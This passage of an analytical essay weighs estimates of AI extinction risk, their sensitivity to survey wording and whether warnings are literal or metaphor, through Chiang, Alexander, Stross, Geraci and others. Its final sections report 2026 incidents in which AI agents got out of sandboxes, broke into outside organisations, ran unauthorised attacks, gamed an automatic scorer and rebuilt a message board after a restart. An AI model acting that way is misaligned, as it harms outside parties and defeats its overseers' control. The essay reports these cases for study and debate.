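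People could estimate the probability from similar events instead, but they disagree about which events are similar. Humans have invented thousands of technologies and none has killed everyone, which suggests a tiny probability. But the Neanderthals disappeared after a more inventive species moved in, which suggests a large probability if AI is more like a species than a tool. The two sides are mostly arguing about which comparison to use.

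These forecasts are also hard to check. If a weather forecaster often gives a 10 percent chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. We can't do this for extinction, which can happen only once. Suppose one person gives it a 10 percent chance by 2036 and another gives it 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here then, that favors the second forecast by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.9, which is almost no evidence.

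### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every *occupation*, said 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. Among those asked about tasks, some had to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, while others had to give probabilities for fixed years. The second group's answers implied a date twice as far away.

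Extinction estimates can change much more depending on how the question is asked. In one study, the Forecasting Research Institute gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey, because someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair reason to think the 5 percent figure reflects what researchers believe, but it doesn't show that the belief is well founded.

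The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. People who go to a talk about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, and the wording was also slightly different.

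Expert surveys have a milder version of this problem. In the Delphi study, people could nominate themselves, and only a fifth of those the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. AI Impacts took more care, leaving risk out of its invitation and paying respondents. About 15 percent of the people it contacted responded. Those who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the full sample, so the result probably wasn't caused by activists being more likely to respond. But it is hard to call these respondents experts on the question.

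### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues tried to find where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to break each guest's argument in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which could be present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The models then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find premises that could not both be true.

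The basic disagreements were mostly about causal claims (40 percent) and forecasts (26 percent), which made up only 29 and 11 percent of the premises. Present facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the disagreements. Values accounted for 11 percent of the disagreements, also less than their share of the premises.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capable AI systems will arrive and whether people could recover from their mistakes. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones, as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says that people get no second chance after an existential failure.

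The analysis has limits. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, this podcast favours scientific topics, and people often leave their values unstated. The models tried to fill in what speakers left out, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But the reviewers were judging whether the models had extracted the arguments faithfully, which is easier than judging where two arguments conflict.

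If the finding is right that people disagree about forecasts and causes rather than about whether extinction would be bad, evidence should in principle narrow the gap, but it has been slow to do so. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months examining each other's reasons. That project also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes, yet the experts' estimates hardly moved.

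### Is a guess better than nothing?

Shendruk objects to p(doom) because a percentage sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim that no data support. This is a good objection to the way people quote the numbers. "More than 10 percent" looks like a measurement, and newspapers print it beside figures that were actually measured.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody has an objective probability but argues that expert guesses should still inform policy. AI Impacts adds that governments act on some guess whatever they do, since leaving AI alone assumes that the danger is small. The surveys also disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

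For some decisions the exact number hardly matters. With eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent equals about 30 million deaths on average, which would justify spending far more on safety research than anyone does now, if that research works. But whether it is worth halting AI development for decades may depend on whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 40 percent, because a halt could cause many deaths by delaying new medicines.

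## Is the fear meant literally or as a metaphor?

Giving a probability of extinction makes sense only if the speaker means a real event. Some critics doubt that people who warn about runaway AI mean one. They think the warnings are really about big business or Judgment Day, and their many images of demons, magic paws and planets covered in paperclips encourage this suspicion.

What people say about AI and extinction falls into four kinds:

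1. A literal prediction. The speaker means that the event may happen as described.
2. A story that illustrates a literal claim. The events are fictional, but they show what would follow if people built a certain kind of machine.
3. A figurative word inside a literal claim, such as "escape", "rogue" or "wants".
4. A fear that stands for something else. A fear of machines might really be about capitalism, for example, whether or not the speaker realises it.

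### Sorting the warnings

In 2026, Hubinger warned that there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. This is a literal prediction, with a specific outcome and time frame.

The 2023 extinction statement is also literal, although it sets a priority rather than making a forecast. Signing it meant accepting that the risk is real, but not that it has a particular size or cause. Some signatories may have used "extinction" loosely to mean any enormous disaster, and the one-sentence statement left them no room to explain.

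The best-known story is the paperclip maximiser, which Nick Bostrom described in a 2003 paper. A superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People tell this story to illustrate the claim that a machine with a narrow goal and enough power would use up what people need, even without hating anyone. None of them expects a machine to literally cover the planet in paperclips.

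Yudkowsky has said that the story was meant to teach a different lesson. In his version, people give the machine some other goal, and it ends up pursuing a pointless one, such as making tiny shapes that look like paperclips. Chatbots that understand what people mean are some evidence against Bostrom's version, in which people choose the goal badly. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's, in which the machine ends up with a goal that nobody chose, like the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot.

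Wiener used the monkey's paw in the same way. After retelling the story, he stated its point in plain words, so the argument doesn't depend on the story. Stephen Hawking similarly compared humanity to ants in a valley that an engineer floods for a hydroelectric dam. The engineer has nothing against the ants, but they drown.

Amodei's September essay uses a figurative phrase inside a literal claim. He wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face case had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". This is a reasonable description of hundreds of agents working together, some at the expense of their own scores, even if they felt no devotion. He meant his warning about a botnet literally.

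The fear is easiest to find as a metaphor in fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill every human but one. Audiences could take it as a play about factories and revolution without expecting real robots. Outside fiction, the people who read a warning as a metaphor are mostly its critics, and those who gave the warning usually object.

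### The corporation in disguise

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most famous argument of this sort in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already behave like this AI, because they pursue a goal single-mindedly, ignore the side effects and try to destroy all competitors. He also argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine it as a kindly genie, or as a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for people to follow. In his view, people in Silicon Valley imagine it as "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they know.

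Chiang also borrows the term "insight" from psychology, where it means recognising one's own condition. An AI that covered the planet with strawberries would lack insight, since it would never ask whether this was a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them can presumably ask that question, but the market doesn't reward them for it.

Chiang thinks the fear is probably sincere. If it were a trick to distract the public from what technology companies do, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

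The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied a few weeks later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the resemblance, since companies and the feared AI would both be good at pursuing goals that leave out most of what people value. But he denies that it counts against the fear. He compares it to calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole, which astronomers don't treat as evidence about black holes. He also distrusts diagnoses of projection, where people are said to attribute their own faults to others. He has seen amateurs tell a woman who thinks her husband hates their children that she must hate them herself, and then learn that the husband was abusing the children.

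Alexander adds that the fear did not begin in Silicon Valley, because Bostrom was at Oxford and philosophers and scientists took it up before the billionaires did. This part of his reply is weaker, since Silicon Valley money later helped sustain the community worried about AI. But if technologists fear AI because they see their own ruthlessness in it, as Chiang argues, the fear should be common among tycoons and rare among everyone else. Few of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey can have been tycoons, yet about half of those who answered the questions on extinction or disempowerment gave it at least a 10 percent chance.

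A commenter on Slate Star Codex thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only as a way to examine them. On that reading, the two men hardly disagree. Chiang's comparison may even help the argument of the people he criticises. He finds it odd that a machine could be brilliant and never question its goal, yet he describes companies full of intelligent people that do much the same because nothing rewards them for stopping. Training might also fail to reward an AI for stopping.

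Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, used the comparison differently in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' conference that same December. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and uses their history to predict how newer AIs will behave. He says a company has an official goal, such as making cars or selling insurance, and a hidden paperclip goal, which is revenue. Companies that don't bring in enough revenue go bust or are bought by bigger ones. They usually make money by pursuing the official goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when car makers lobbied for laws that favoured cars over trams. Stross counts the makers of cars, roads and fuel as a single system that kills about 1.25 million people a year.

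This describes well how a system can do great harm without anyone intending it, and it resembles Critch and Russell's story about automated firms. But it does not explain extinction, because a company that killed all its customers and workers would have no revenue, whereas an AI that could run its own factories might not need customers or workers. Corporations are also slow, as Stross says, which gives governments decades to respond.

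### A religion with or without a heaven

Stross rejects the idea of a "singularity", the moment when self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. He calls transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to it, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and thinks anything that looks like a religion probably is one.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He lists three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in there. He finds all three in popular books on robotics, whose writers dislike the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to enter it by copying their minds into machines.

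The main texts are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how they even promise to bring back the dead by simulating them so precisely that the copy would be as good as the original. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when robots arrived in a factory. He argues that religious tradition there makes it easier to welcome robots into ordinary life.

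In everyday English an apocalypse is a catastrophe, but in the scriptures that Geraci studies it ends with a perfect kingdom, and Moravec and Kurzweil kept the happy ending. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects the catastrophe but no kingdom after it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts from the same hope that technology will mend the world and free the mind from the body. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, connects this hope with the fear. He points out that religious prophets of destruction also promise salvation, and he sees AI doomsaying as faith in technology disguised as fear of it.

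Johnson's description fits Yudkowsky and Soares fairly well, because they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. It fits others badly. For example, an essay in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* gave a similar warning but offered no paradise. A resemblance in manner is even weaker evidence. AP (2025) described Geoffrey Hinton as "like a modern-day prophet", but a volcanologist who tells a town to leave also sounds like one.

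In 2010 Geraci did not address whether the parallels show that the predictions are false, because he was interested in how such promises shape public debate and funding, plausible or not. Geraci (2018) goes further in *Engineering Prophecies*, writing that the parallels "call into question" the coming of godlike machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He concedes that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike most prophets, can point to measurable technical progress, but he objects that a rising curve does not account for surprises, economics and limited resources.

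A long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for the end of the world, but it is much less relevant to a claim that researchers can test on a machine. Geraci noted that Kurzweil was by then working at Google on software that suggested replies to emails, and thought the leap from there to godlike machines was far greater than their proponents admitted. The leap is still large, but eight years later, software that also works by predicting language writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

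### A myth that hides who has power

Other critics see the fear as a myth in the political sense, a story that draws attention away from the people in charge. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces the field's bold predictions to vague basic concepts, the worldviews of people with a stake in AI, and the temptation to profit from the turmoil around it. Bareis and colleagues borrow Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with today's real ones. A company might well prefer a hearing about superintelligence to one about its market share. These criticisms overlap with the charges of hype and TESCREAL ideology, and they have the same limit, since a story that is useful to the powerful can still be true.

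Someone can take the fear literally and still think it is false. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the warnings from Anthropic's employees but, despite the title, takes them entirely literally. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that larger language models won't be enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a trope from the 1960s. These are factual objections that evidence can decide. The age of the idea is a poor argument against it, because what matters is how much AI research AI can now do, and the companies' figures for that have been rising quickly.

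In their 2021 book *Calamity Theory*, the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods are surprised that philosophers of existential risk never discuss the word "existential". For thinkers such as Simone de Beauvoir, existence means having a body, depending on others and knowing that one will die, and risk is part of this. In the literature on existential risk, "existential" merely means that all of humanity is at stake.

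Schuster and Woods read Bostrom as wanting to protect humanity partly so that it can stop being human, since he hopes it will eventually give way to something more intelligent and less fragile. They also think that talking about humanity as a whole hides how unequally people already face danger, for example because of racism or colonialism. To show what perfect machines might take away, they ask whether chess is still a game if a program always wins.

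In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods call the paperclip story "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips. That is a good objection to Bostrom's version if the story is meant to describe what a sensible company would do. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's version, in which nobody asks for paperclips. The book is most convincing in its criticism of the future Bostrom hopes for, but a reader can reject that future and still want to know whether an AI could kill everyone. Schuster and Woods themselves call Bostrom's analysis of how hard it would be to give a machine human ethics "astute".

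### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis and colleagues examined whether academic writing about the danger relies on such images. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 entries, which they cut to 110 by removing duplicates and reading the abstracts, and then to 81 by reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and noted how it defined AI and tied it to existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and which economic, material or political conditions it mentioned.

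Many of the papers present AI as a rival that has to beat people. Bareis and colleagues trace this image to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, and to later contests in chess and Go. They see it even in the name of a popular test for language models, "Humanity's Last Exam". Some papers also attribute an inner life to AI. One author expects it to develop motivations when it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Papers also tend to switch from "AI" to "AGI", artificial general intelligence, without defining AGI or explaining how AI would become it.

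Bareis and colleagues think the numbers are rhetorical too, because a calculated probability makes a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. They found few exceptions to these habits. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what would limit the growth of machine intelligence, and gives the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller as an example. Another author, Leggett, compares uncontrolled AI with an economy whose single goal is a return on capital, much as Chiang and Stross do.

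Their review has important limits. It ended almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. They acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate, but the review covers only peer-reviewed work in two databases, so it excludes Carlsmith's report and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They also give no counts when they write that "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" share a feature, so a reader cannot tell whether machine consciousness matters in ten of the papers or forty.

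The review of 81 papers concludes that these futures are closer to wishful worries than to plausible ones that policymakers must prioritise. This goes further than its evidence, because someone outside those papers may have argued the case well. The review's checklist for readers is more useful than its verdict. Readers can use it to check, among other things, which metaphors an author uses for people and machines, whether "AI" turns into "AGI" along the way, and whether the author gains from the attention. They could apply the same checks to critics, since "corporations are slow AIs" is also a metaphor.

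### Taking the image out

People who mean the warning literally can point out that scientists often use metaphors. Critics accused Charles Darwin of treating natural selection as a kind of god that chooses which animals live. He answered that nobody objects when an author writes that gravity rules the planets, because everyone knows what the expression means. The theory of natural selection is true even though natural selection doesn't literally choose anything.

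The mechanism behind the fear also doesn't require a human-like mind. For example, the boat that circled in a lagoon had no feelings about the race.

Metaphors can still mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "understand" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead to see whether anyone was still convinced.

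We can use his advice to test a warning about AI by asking what we would observe if the warning were true and whether the speaker would accept a version without the metaphor.

| The statement | Without the image | What we would observe if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| A paperclip maximiser would destroy the world | A capable AI with a narrow goal would use up what people need to live | In trials, agents damage things that their goal leaves out, and the damage grows with their abilities |
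| The agents wanted the flag | The agents kept looking for ways to the flag when their first attempts failed | People close one route and the agents find another |
| With AI we are summoning a demon | People are building something that they will not be able to control | Developers try to stop or correct a system and fail |
| The runaway AI is really capitalism | Companies harm people in pursuit of profit | Monopolies, predatory loans and lobbying, whatever AI does |

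Musk would presumably accept the plain version of his remark about the demon. But Hubinger would surely reject "companies harm people in pursuit of profit" as a replacement for his estimate, so he does not mean it as a metaphor for capitalism. Chiang could reply that Hubinger doesn't know why he is afraid. The test cannot settle that, because it only shows what speakers mean.

Some statements fail the first question. Virilio's "general accident" fails because he used the name for several quite different events. Altman's remark about sailing in unknown waters also fails. Put plainly, it means that OpenAI doesn't know what will happen next, and almost anything that happened would fit that.

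### What the reading changes

People who take the fear literally will want developers to contain and monitor their systems, and governments to be able to slow them down, while people who read it as a metaphor for corporations will want competition law and stricter regulation of business. In 2017 Chiang was much more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine becoming self-aware.

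These remedies can conflict. If a government broke up the largest AI companies to reduce their power, more competitors might enter and speed up the race, which would be worse on the literal reading. If it allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, it would strengthen the firms Chiang distrusts. Other measures suit both readings. Outside inspectors with legal powers could discover both badly secured tests and abuses of customers, and liability for damage would give companies a reason to prevent them.

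Bareis and colleagues rightly point out that when politicians spend time on one possible future, they have less time for other things. That is a reason to ask how likely each danger is, but not to assume that the more dramatic one is imaginary.

Whether the fear is meant literally or as a metaphor also determines what counts as evidence. Experiments on how AI agents behave when a task is impossible are directly relevant to the literal fear, but they have little relevance to whether capitalism resembles a machine, which depends more on how companies treat their customers and workers.

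An illustrative story can be a first step towards an estimate, though it is not evidence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a division of labour borrowed from insurance: some people write detailed stories of catastrophes, others act as underwriters and put numbers on them, and decision-makers combine the results. The paper recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which makes sense because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are likely to overrate it. It also recommends stories rich in causes and in ways people might limit the damage. An underwriter could work with a story about agents that steal passwords for a power grid, but not with a devil in Silicon Valley's image. The paperclip story would also be almost useless, since it skips everything between the factory and the end of the world.

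### Did "escape" become literal in 2026?

Before 2026, people mostly used "escape" to describe imaginary machines. In July of that year, people used it to describe what OpenAI's agents had done. Saying instead that the agents got out of their sandboxes and ran their own code on another company's servers loses nothing important.

"Escape" suggests both getting past a barrier and getting away. OpenAI's agents did only the first, because they were still running on the company's computers. They were like a prisoner who commits fraud by telephone from inside the prison.

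Several of the other incidents were break-ins, not escapes. The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google that broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests already had an open connection to the internet.

"Rogue" has also become partly literal. In the sense of acting without permission, it fits the agents that wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. The evidence that agents turned against their makers is much weaker, because they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The agents also rebuilt their message board after the restart, so it is accurate in a limited sense to write that they "wanted" to communicate, whether or not they felt anything.

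"Escape" would be fully literal if a model copied itself to computers that its developer could not switch off and kept running there. None of the companies or outside investigators reported this happening in the incidents of 2026.
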